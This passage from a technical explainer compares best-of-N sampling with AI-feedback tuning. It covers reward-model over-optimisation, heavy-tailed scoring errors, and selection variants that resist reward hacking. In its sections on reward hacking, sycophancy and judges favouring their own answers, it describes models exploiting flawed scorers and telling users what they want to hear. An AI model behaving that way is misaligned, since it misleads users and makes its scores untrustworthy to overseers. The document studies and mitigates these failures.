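The finding means that a comparison with best-of-N can depend on what "untuned" means. A generator fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers has had no preference training, yet a single sample from it, without any selection, can match a model trained with AI feedback. UltraLM-13B was in a weaker position because it had learned from UltraChat, which Sharma and colleagues list among the datasets that GPT-3.5 models wrote, while GPT-4 supplied the feedback. Fine-tuning on better examples may have produced part of the improvement that both best-of-16 and PPO gave in that study.

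Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem that also applies to best-of-N selection. A model chooses among 100 possible answers ranked by quality. A strong teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. One copy of the student learned from 500,000 of the teacher's answers, and another learned from 500,000 pairs of its own answers, labelled according to true quality. Both copies improved, but the one trained on the teacher's answers improved more, because the labelled pairs contained almost no answers as good as the teacher's.

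Best-of-5 would have the same difficulty. If the student's answers follow a normal curve, a perfect selector adds 1.16 standard deviations to the average. Raising the average from the 40th percentile to the 80th would therefore require a standard deviation of 34 percentile points, but even answers spread uniformly over the whole range have a standard deviation of only 29 points. Selection and AI feedback both work with answers the generator already produces, while a strong teacher's examples add new ones.

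The pretrained model also limits what feedback can do. Sharma and colleagues tuned Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on preferences over either their own answers or each other's. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on preferences over its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by only 2.6 points, so a tuned model's win over another company's untuned model with best-of-5 may be due more to the pretrained models than to the methods.

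The researchers limit their conclusion to AI feedback, where the judging model can also write good answers easily, so the results do not show that preference training in general is useless. People are often better at choosing between answers than at writing them, and human feedback has repeatedly improved on human-written examples. AI feedback may also help with goals other than following instructions, such as making a model safer.

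### Does selection still help after tuning?

Developers can combine the two methods by running best-of-N on a tuned model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLAIF-V* to reduce hallucination in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Hallucination here means describing things that the image does not show.

For each image and question, the model wrote several answers. A second model split each answer into separate claims, such as what time a clock reads, and a vision-language model judged each claim as a yes-or-no question. In each pair of answers, the one with fewer rejected claims was preferred. The researchers tuned the model on these pairs with DPO, and collected new answers and labels four times as it improved. In one version, a 34-billion-parameter model labelled answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B, and in the other, OmniLMM 12B labelled its own answers.

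Yu and colleagues did not need a separate reward model to select answers afterwards. DPO raises the tuned model's probability of preferred answers relative to the reference model's, so the ratio of the two probabilities can score an answer. They averaged the logarithm of this ratio over the answer's tokens, because the total favoured short answers. The table gives the share of answers that contained a hallucination.

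| Model and method | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, untuned | 54.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Tuned | 10.5% | 44.5% | 32.3% |
| Tuned, best-of-32 | 6.8% | 39.7% | 28.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, untuned | 19.4% | 52.7% | 36.5% |
| Tuned | 4.5% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Tuned, best-of-16 | 4.5% | 29.5% | 26.0% |

Selection after tuning helped in five of the six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth. For the 7B model, most of the improvement came from tuning, and selection added a little. For the 12B model on MMHal-Bench, selection added 6.3 points, more than the 4.2 points from tuning.

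The MHumanEval figures are the most valuable because people judged those answers, rather than the selector that chose them. But the test has only 146 questions, so the improvement from 35.6% to 29.5% means nine fewer answers with a hallucination. One such result could be luck, but that is less likely because the results point the same way across tests and models.

Yu and colleagues also used the tuned 12B model's scores to select answers from untuned LLaVA 1.5 7B and from Qwen-VL-Chat, another open model. Hallucination fell in both models, and it fell further than when they selected by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model. The improvement therefore didn't come only from picking the most predictable answer.

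Best-of-5 sampling from the untuned LLaVA model might have matched the tuned version on Object HalBench, where the untuned model hallucinated in 54.5% of answers and the tuned model in 10.5%. If every question carried the same risk and a perfect selector chose among five answers, 0.545⁵, or 4.8%, of the chosen answers would contain a hallucination. The true figure would be higher because some images are much harder than others and no selector is perfect. But unlike the pretrained LLaMA 7B, the untuned LLaVA model writes accurate answers often enough for selection to have a chance of working.

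WebGPT found little benefit in running best-of-N on the model tuned with reinforcement learning rather than on the imitation model. Nakano and colleagues thought this might be because both steps relied on the same reward model, and training had already used up most of its useful guidance. RLAIF-V is a partial counterexample, since its selector came from the same feedback as its tuning, yet selecting answers with it still improved them.

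Their other explanation was a loss of variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models at each stage of RLHF. They found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models fine-tuned on examples, but gave much less varied outputs. Choosing the best of several outputs helps less when the outputs are more alike. Bagirov and colleagues' coding model, for example, did better on a single attempt after training but slightly worse over 128 attempts.

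Raising the temperature brings back some variety, but it may also bring back worse answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, people compared summaries from the PPO-tuned model at temperature 1 with the same model's summaries at temperature 0. They preferred the more random ones only 17% of the time. If the temperature-0 summary were always better than 83% of the samples, a perfect selector with five samples would beat it in

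1 − 0.83⁵ = 61%

of comparisons, instead of the 83% that best-of-5 achieves against a single random sample. An ordinary selector could easily do worse than no selection at all. The DPO-tuned model kept its quality much better as the temperature rose, so it would probably be a better source of candidates.

Developers can instead train on the highest score in a group of samples, in line with Nakano and colleagues' suggestion to reward a model for its results after selection. A model trained this way should be compared with others at the N it was trained for, because its single answers may be no better than before.

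### Do untuned models overtake tuned ones with enough samples?

If tuning makes a model's answers less varied, an untuned model might overtake the tuned one as N grows. The best-known evidence for this comes from mathematics, programming and similar tasks, where a program can check the answer. It concerns models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from that check instead of from a person or an AI judge. RLVR is related to RLAIF, but the evidence is not about RLAIF itself.

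Researchers compare untuned and tuned models using pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, which is equivalent to best-of-k with a perfect selector. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared the pass@k of base models and their RLVR-trained versions across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. Training often raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt, but with many attempts the trained models solved no more problems than the base models, and sometimes fewer. The paper concludes that the base models could already produce all the lines of reasoning the trained models used, and that training made some lines of reasoning more likely and eliminated others.

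To see how the order can reverse, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 50% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 58% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

At five attempts the trained model is still far ahead, and the base model overtakes it only at eighteen. The crossover point in practice depends on the model and the problems, but a finding about hundreds of attempts is weak evidence about best-of-5.

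*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to ordinary RLVR reinforcing only reasoning that succeeded, which teaches the model nothing about problems just beyond its reach. The paper disputes that this limit is permanent and argues that a suitable curriculum, meaning a planned choice of what the model practises on and when, can overcome it. It also proposes testing this by giving the trained and base models the same large number of attempts at each problem. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails, training has added an ability. If it only does better on the first attempt, training has made answers that the base model could already find more likely.

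RLAIF may behave differently from RLVR because a reward model or AI judge gives some answers higher scores than others even when all of them are poor. Training can therefore still improve the model where RLVR gets no signal, though unreliable scores could make it worse.

The other reason is that pass@k assumes someone can recognise the right answer among hundreds. A program can do this for a sum but not for advice or an essay. Even in school mathematics, Song and colleagues' reward models often missed a correct solution. An untuned model that writes one excellent essay in 500 has the advantage only if the selector finds that essay.

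## When does the top-scoring sample stop being the best one?

The top-scoring sample stops being the best when the answers that the reward model scores highest are worse than those it scores slightly lower. A larger N makes it more likely that one of these overrated answers is selected, so quality can fall while the score keeps rising. This is uncommon with five samples, but it happens when the reward model often misjudges answers that look good.

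### How more candidates can lower quality

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly half the time. The reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, with one exception: one answer in 200 is wrong but polished, and these answers get the highest scores of all. The reward model still puts 99% of correct-wrong pairs in the right order. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the candidates include at least one correct answer and no polished wrong one, which has probability

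0.995ᴺ − 0.495ᴺ

| N | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 94.6% |
| 7 | 95.8% |
| 16 | 92.3% |
| 64 | 72.6% |
| 256 | 27.7% |

The first few extra samples help because they often add a correct answer to a set that had none. After seven samples, nearly every set already contains a correct answer, so another sample mainly adds another chance of drawing a polished wrong one. The average score of the top-scoring sample rises throughout.

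Real reward models have weak spots like this because they learn from comparisons of ordinary answers. An answer the generator writes once in 10,000 attempts may resemble nothing in the training data, so its score is a guess. Some of these guesses are too low and some too high, and selection keeps the ones that are too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

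Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general rule. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at quantile u of the score. The expected quality of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

and one more sample changes it by

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ uᴺ(1 − u) dQ(u)

A new sample changes the selection only if it scores higher than the current winner. The factor uᴺ is the chance that the first N samples all fall below quantile u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one lands above it. Their product is largest at u = N/(N+1). Whether the fifth sample helps therefore depends mostly on whether quality is still rising around the 80th percentile of the score. For the 65th sample, the relevant point is the 98.5th percentile. If Q keeps rising up to the highest scores, more samples never lower expected quality.

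Khalaf and colleagues state that as N grows, quality under best-of-N either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. This holds if Q changes direction at most once, but Gui, Shao and colleagues show that quality under best-of-N can change direction as often as Q does. For example, if a reward model's top 1% of answers were bad but its top 0.01% were good again, quality could rise, fall and rise again.

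### Ordinary noise and heavy-tailed errors

Random error in the scores does not by itself make quality fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality, and the error only shrinks the gain.

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from good quality. Suppose a good answer has quality 1, a bad answer has quality 0, and the score is the quality plus a random error. The table shows how many times more likely the good answer is than the bad one to receive a given score.

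| Type of error | Score of 3 | Score of 6 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 245 | 290 million |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

When errors in the score are normally distributed, a higher score is stronger evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises, and with heavy-tailed errors it weakens toward nothing. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that when quality has an upper limit, the quality of the best-of-N sample approaches that limit as N grows under normal errors, levels off below it under Laplace errors, and returns to that of a random sample under heavy-tailed errors.

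How soon the decline begins depends on how heavy the tails of the scoring errors are. When half the answers were correct and the errors followed Student's t distribution, the best N was 5 with one degree of freedom (very heavy tails), 11 with three and about 23 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these values. In a separate simulation with heavy tails, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32, so a more accurate selector delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

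Heavy tails can also defeat the KL penalty used in RLHF. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can then reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, with no gain in quality. For example, if a worthless answer scores 10,000, raising its frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average reward but only 0.006 nats to the KL divergence.

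In tests, reward model scores showed little sign of heavy tails. The scores that Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest increases, in sequences that the chat model would almost never write. The search did not cover every possible text, and future reward models may behave differently.

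Quality can fall without heavy tails if the size of the errors depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, but the highest go mostly to mediocre answers, because mediocre answers with large errors are more common than exceptional answers. In simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues, errors that were largest on bad answers could leave best-of-N worse than a random sample. One of the selectors whose results declined ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

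### Measuring the rise and fall

The standard measurements come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements to track quality across thousands of samples would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human-written examples, against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO.

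In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a gives the early gain and b the strength of the later decline. The reinforcement learning curve is unreliable near zero, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

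The peak for best-of-N comes from setting the slope to zero:

R(d) = a·d − b·d²
slope = a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b)

The gain at the peak is a²/(4b). It falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same steps give a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1).

Larger proxy reward models produced higher peaks and weaker declines in the gold score, with a and b changing smoothly as size increased. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. A generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost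 the same KL divergence.

Best-of-N improved and then over-optimised at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the KL divergence without affecting either score, so KL divergence is a poor scale for judging whether best-of-5 or an RLAIF-tuned model is closer to over-optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher gold peak. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

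They attribute a to the effects of ordinary noise and b mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails, and light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not have caused the decline, so they think error and quality were linked.

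The gold model also made mistakes. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, best-of-N returned the right answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 it returned an answer about tornadoes (−0.34), and with 30,000 it returned one about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the right answer, at 0.55. An experiment like this compares the proxy only with the gold model, so it doesn't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want.

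### Later tests

The models in that experiment and the exact values of a and b are now of historical interest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the design with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they drew up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any N.

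This peak gain grew linearly with √(log M). Five hundred times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only 40%, so extra data gives diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. The same relationship held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with the tilted distribution that KL-penalised training aims for, and when a third of the labels were wrong. Their theory implies that the KL divergence worth using also grows only with log M, so a reward model trained on few comparisons supports only a small search.

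Over-optimisation also appears outside this set-up. DPO and related methods show a similar rise and fall, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less under these methods than one with 1 billion. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as N grew, the selected actions more often had over-optimistic scores.

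### When are five samples too many?

Best-of-5 shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.81 nats, so d, the square root of that divergence in Gao and colleagues' work, is at most 0.90. If their curve holds, the share of the peak gain that best-of-5 achieves depends only on the value of d at the peak.

| N at which quality peaks | Share of the peak gain reached by best-of-5 |
|---|---|
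| 16 | 89% |
| 64 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 60% |

Five samples would be past the peak only if b were more than 0.56 times a, which would take a very poor reward model. Five samples also rarely include an answer with an extreme score. If a reward model's scores are unreliable only for its top 1% of answers, 4.9% of best-of-5 winners will come from that group, compared with 47% of best-of-64 winners. Good results at small N therefore don't show that a selector will work at large N.

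Five samples are too many when polished wrong answers are common. Suppose again that half the answers are correct, but that polished wrong answers make up 20% of the total instead of 0.5%. The selector always prefers a polished wrong answer to a correct one, but it still does better than chance overall, getting 60% of correct-wrong pairs right, because it ranks correct answers above the other wrong ones. The probability of returning a correct answer is 0.8ᴺ − 0.3ᴺ, which is 50% for one sample, 55% for two and only 33% for five.

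Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for such cases in public data. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and programming, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming, and these are four of them:

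| Reward model | Correct-wrong pairs in the right order | Best N | Percentage points lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |

Where the best N is 1, users would have done better with a single random sample than with best-of-5. Nemotron had this problem even though it was by far the largest reward model in the group. Starling had it too, although its scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, so a normal-looking spread of scores does not make a selector safe.

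The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and come with an explanation, but less likely to include examples or tests. These are correlations, so they don't prove which feature caused the high scores.

The failure also depended on the generator. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, those that Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average. Among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, those it scored highest were correct less often than average, by about the same amount. A study that uses one selector to compare two generators could therefore raise one generator's score and lower the other's.

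How answers are formatted for a reward model can also matter. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the reward model Tulu 3 8B did best at N = 64 when given both the question and the answer, with no clear decline up to N = 256. When given only the answer, placed where the user's message would normally go, its results peaked at N = 4 and then fell by six percentage points. Leaving out the question but keeping the usual layout caused no clear decline, so the unusual layout probably contributed to the drop.

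### What AI scorers tend to reward

The polished programs illustrate a wider problem with RLAIF, because AI scorers respond to features that often accompany quality but can also appear without it. Length is the simplest such feature. Gui, Shao and colleagues included a deliberately naive selector that rewards verbosity, and on all five kinds of task its top-scoring answers were correct less often than average. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how verbose a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This suggests that AI judges rely heavily on what is easy to count, though it doesn't show that they prefer long answers.

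Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to detect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used best-of-N to test whether a reward model encourages it. If choosing the top-scoring answer from more samples makes answers more sycophantic, the reward model must be rewarding sycophancy or something correlated with it.

The reward model, which Anthropic used to train Claude 2, was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The researchers drew 32 answers per prompt from an earlier Claude model and used the reward model to select the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" selector by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the same reward model scored it.

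The ordinary reward model consistently chose more sycophantic answers than the version with the added request. But as N increased, the ordinary reward model made the model less likely to change its answers to suit the user's beliefs or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Claude 2's reinforcement learning used the same reward model, yet repetition of users' mistakes increased during training, although the starting model and training prompts were also different. The tendency to praise work that the user liked increased too.

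A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore reflects a bias toward detail and persuasive writing as well as toward agreement. The agreeable answers were also unusually strong, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples.

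Finally, the researchers told the generator to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect selector found a truthful answer about 75% of the time, but the Claude 2 reward model chose one only about 25% of the time. AI feedback was probably not the main cause of this gap, since the AI judgements used to train the reward model covered only harmlessness. Crowdworkers also became less reliable at preferring the truth as the misconceptions got harder.

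AI judges may also favour their own writing, or writing like it. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had models from four families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. A judge may score its own family's answers highly because they are good, so the researchers compared different judges' verdicts on each family's answers. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

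Familiarity may explain much of this effect. On average, judges from the same model family as an answer gave each of its tokens about twice the probability that judges from another family did. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. The judges also reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, more than the 50% expected from random choices.

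Best-of-N depends only on how a judge ranks the samples, and a judge can rank its own answers favourably even if it grades them harshly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than other judges did, by 0.3 to 2.9 places on average. One judge, Terra, gave its own answers lower marks than other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. Some of that high ranking was deserved, since Terra's answers were the second best overall.

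Other researchers doubt that self-preference is so widespread. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. A fair test would check whether the judge favours its own wrong answers more than equally bad ones from a similar model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose work they were scoring. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had produced it. Their task involved choices instead of generated text, so it removed the stylistic clues that could reveal an author. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but hiding the author's identity from the judge is an easy precaution.

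### When selection and RLAIF share a scorer

If the same AI scorer both selects among an untuned model's answers and supplies the reward for RLAIF, its biases affect both systems. Suppose 20% of the model's answers flatter the user, and the scorer gives these answers two extra points although they are no better. If the answers otherwise score the same, best-of-5 returns a flattering answer whenever one is among the candidates, which happens 67% of the time. RLAIF with β = 1, run all the way to its target, would produce a model that flatters the user 65% of the time. The two systems would behave almost identically, and neither would be better than the original model.

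When best-of-N and a tuned model rely on the same scorer, their agreement is weak evidence of quality. If two selectors each choose the better of two answers 80% of the time and make independent errors, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If both use the same scorer, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. Gao and colleagues found similar gold scores for best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores, which is consistent with shared errors. *UltraFeedback* used one reward model for both best-of-16 and PPO, so the success of one is only partly independent of the success of the other.

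The overlap isn't complete, because training can lead the model to often give answers it almost never gave before, and the scorer may make new mistakes on them. If best-of-5 and the tuned model start to give different kinds of answers, training may have made some of these rare answers common.

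## Which changes to best-of-N limit reward hacking?

Picking at random among the high-scoring answers, instead of always returning the top one, stops reward hacking from getting worse with more samples. But plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N usually does about as well, and at N = 5 most of the proposed changes make little difference.

### Is plain best-of-N already good enough?

Two theoretical papers measure different things, and so reach different but compatible conclusions about whether choosing N well makes best-of-N optimal. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible method even with an ideal N. Sriraman and Block later proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal.

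Huang and colleagues measured a reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the reference model's answers. They measured success by the average true reward of the answers returned. A reward model with a small ε² can still be badly wrong about a few answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε² of 0.01 could mean that every score is off by 0.1, or that one score in 100 is off by 1 and the rest are exact.

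Best-of-N seeks out concentrated errors. Suppose the reward model errs only on its top-scoring 1/N of answers, and scores each of those too high by δ. Then ε² = δ²/N, so

δ = ε√N

About two-thirds of the time, at least one of the N samples comes from that top group, and best-of-N selects it. With ε = 0.1, the selected sample's score is too high by 0.22 at N = 5 and by 0.8 at N = 64.

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a better model that one would like to match. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of it by at most

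C/N + ε√N

Here C measures coverage. It is the better model's probability of giving an answer divided by the reference model's, averaged over the better model's answers. As N grows, the first term shrinks because good answers are more likely to turn up, and the second grows because of reward hacking. The best balance is at N ≈ (C/ε)^(2/3), where the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3). The best possible method has a worst-case shortfall proportional to ε. Dividing ε by 1,000 would therefore divide that method's shortfall by 1,000, but best-of-N's by only 100.

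Sriraman and Block measured error by the share of random pairs of answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order, and success by the true win rate against the reference model. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model, so the win rate according to the reward model can exceed the true one by at most N times the pairwise error. If the reward model misorders 2% of pairs, the gap is at most 10 percentage points at N = 5. This limit grows with N, so too large an N can still cause reward hacking. But Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no other method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a better win rate than best-of-N with the right N.

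That guarantee is weak for the selectors in use. A selector that misorders 30% of pairs has a limit of 150 points at N = 5, which is too high to rule anything out. "Optimal" here means that no method could have a stronger guarantee.

An example shows how both papers can be right. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true reward of 1, and the rest are worth about 0.1, with tiny differences that determine their order. A method that always returns an answer at the 99th percentile has a win rate of 99% and an average reward of about 0.1. Always returning the rare answer adds less than one percentage point to the win rate but makes the reward about ten times higher. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-N falls short relies on errors about rare, valuable answers, which hardly affect the win rate.

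When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate rank methods the same way, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal. For other tasks, the choice of measure matters. Win rate ignores the size of a loss, so average reward is the better measure if a few very bad answers would cause most of the harm.

### Picking at random from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that more samples cannot harm:

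1. Choose a number M, such as 5.
2. Draw N answers and score them.
3. Return one at random from the top N/M, rounded up.

With M = 5 and N = 5, this is ordinary best-of-5. If M stays at 5, it picks from the top 10 of 50 samples, or the top 100 of 500. Drawing more samples locates the top fifth of the model's answers more precisely, but does not make the selection stricter.

The previous section's example of polished wrong answers shows the benefit. Half of the generator's answers are correct, and one in 200 is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer. The table gives the chance of returning a correct answer.

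| N | Best-of-N | Random pick from the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 97.5% |
| 256 | 27.7% | 97.5% |

Plain best-of-N scores highest at N = 7, reaching 95.8%. The variant scores 1.7 points higher than that with 64 samples, so most of its advantage over plain best-of-64 comes from avoiding a bad choice of N.

A smaller M makes the variant more cautious at N = 5. With M = 2.5, for example, it picks at random from the top two of five answers. If 20% of answers were polished but wrong, this would raise the chance of a correct answer from 33% to 52%, but plain best-of-2 would reach 55% with fewer samples.

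The variant needs no likelihoods or extra scoring, but developers need some true labels to choose M well. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a decline at large N is not a concern.

### A stronger penalty for rare answers

Huang and colleagues also designed a method whose performance does not collapse as N grows. It aims at the distribution that maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. This divergence grows with the square of how many times likelier an answer becomes, so it penalises large increases for rare answers much more heavily than the KL divergence does. The solution is

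π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. In the tilted distribution that KL-penalised training aims for, it grows exponentially with the score.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. It draws N answers, scores them and calculates the cut-off from the scores.
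2. It goes through the answers one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its score above the cut-off. Answers below the cut-off have no chance.
3. It returns the first answer it accepts, or a random one if it accepts none.

Suppose a generator writes a useless answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that answer 10 and every other answer 0.

| Method | How often users see the useless answer |
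|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 0.05% |
| Best-of-8,192 | 56% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 69% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 1 | 0.11% |

Best-of-5 is already safe from an error this rare.

Huang and colleagues compared the new method with plain best-of-8,192 on the small model Phi-3-Mini, using four reward models and three sets of mathematics and science questions. The new method had higher average accuracy in eight of the 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the weakest reward model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, plain best-of-8,192 lowered the generator's accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, plain best-of-8,192 did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4%.

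The comparison favoured the new method because the researchers tuned β but kept N at 8,192. Sriraman and Block point out that plain best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. They also prove that the chi-squared method can have a much worse win rate than picking at random from the top-scoring responses. The chi-squared method doesn't need likelihoods, but in practice choosing β requires true labels.

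### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version that chooses among the N candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to win. Each candidate's chance is proportional to

exp(score / T)

where T is a temperature for the selection step, separate from the temperature of the generator. As T approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. As T grows, it approaches a random pick from the candidates, which amounts to a single sample from the generator.

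Suppose that, among the five answers about red leaves, the selector overrates candidate 5, which is well written but mostly wrong, and gives it a score of 2.0.

| Candidate | Score | Best-of-5 | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mostly wrong) | 2.0 | 100% | 73.1% | 44.0% | 26.1% |
| 3 (right) | 1.9 | 0% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 25.6% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 14.9% |
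| 4 | −1.4 | 0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 13.2% |

At T = 1, soft best-of-5 returns the right answer 40% of the time instead of never. But softening gives a worse result when the selector is right. With the original scores, which ranked candidate 3 first, best-of-5 always returns candidate 3 from this set, but soft best-of-5 at T = 1 returns it only 53% of the time. Softening also makes the result depend on the size of the scores, so a reward model whose scores were twice as large would need twice the temperature to give the same result.

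As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution with β = T. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

sinh²(1/(2T)) / N

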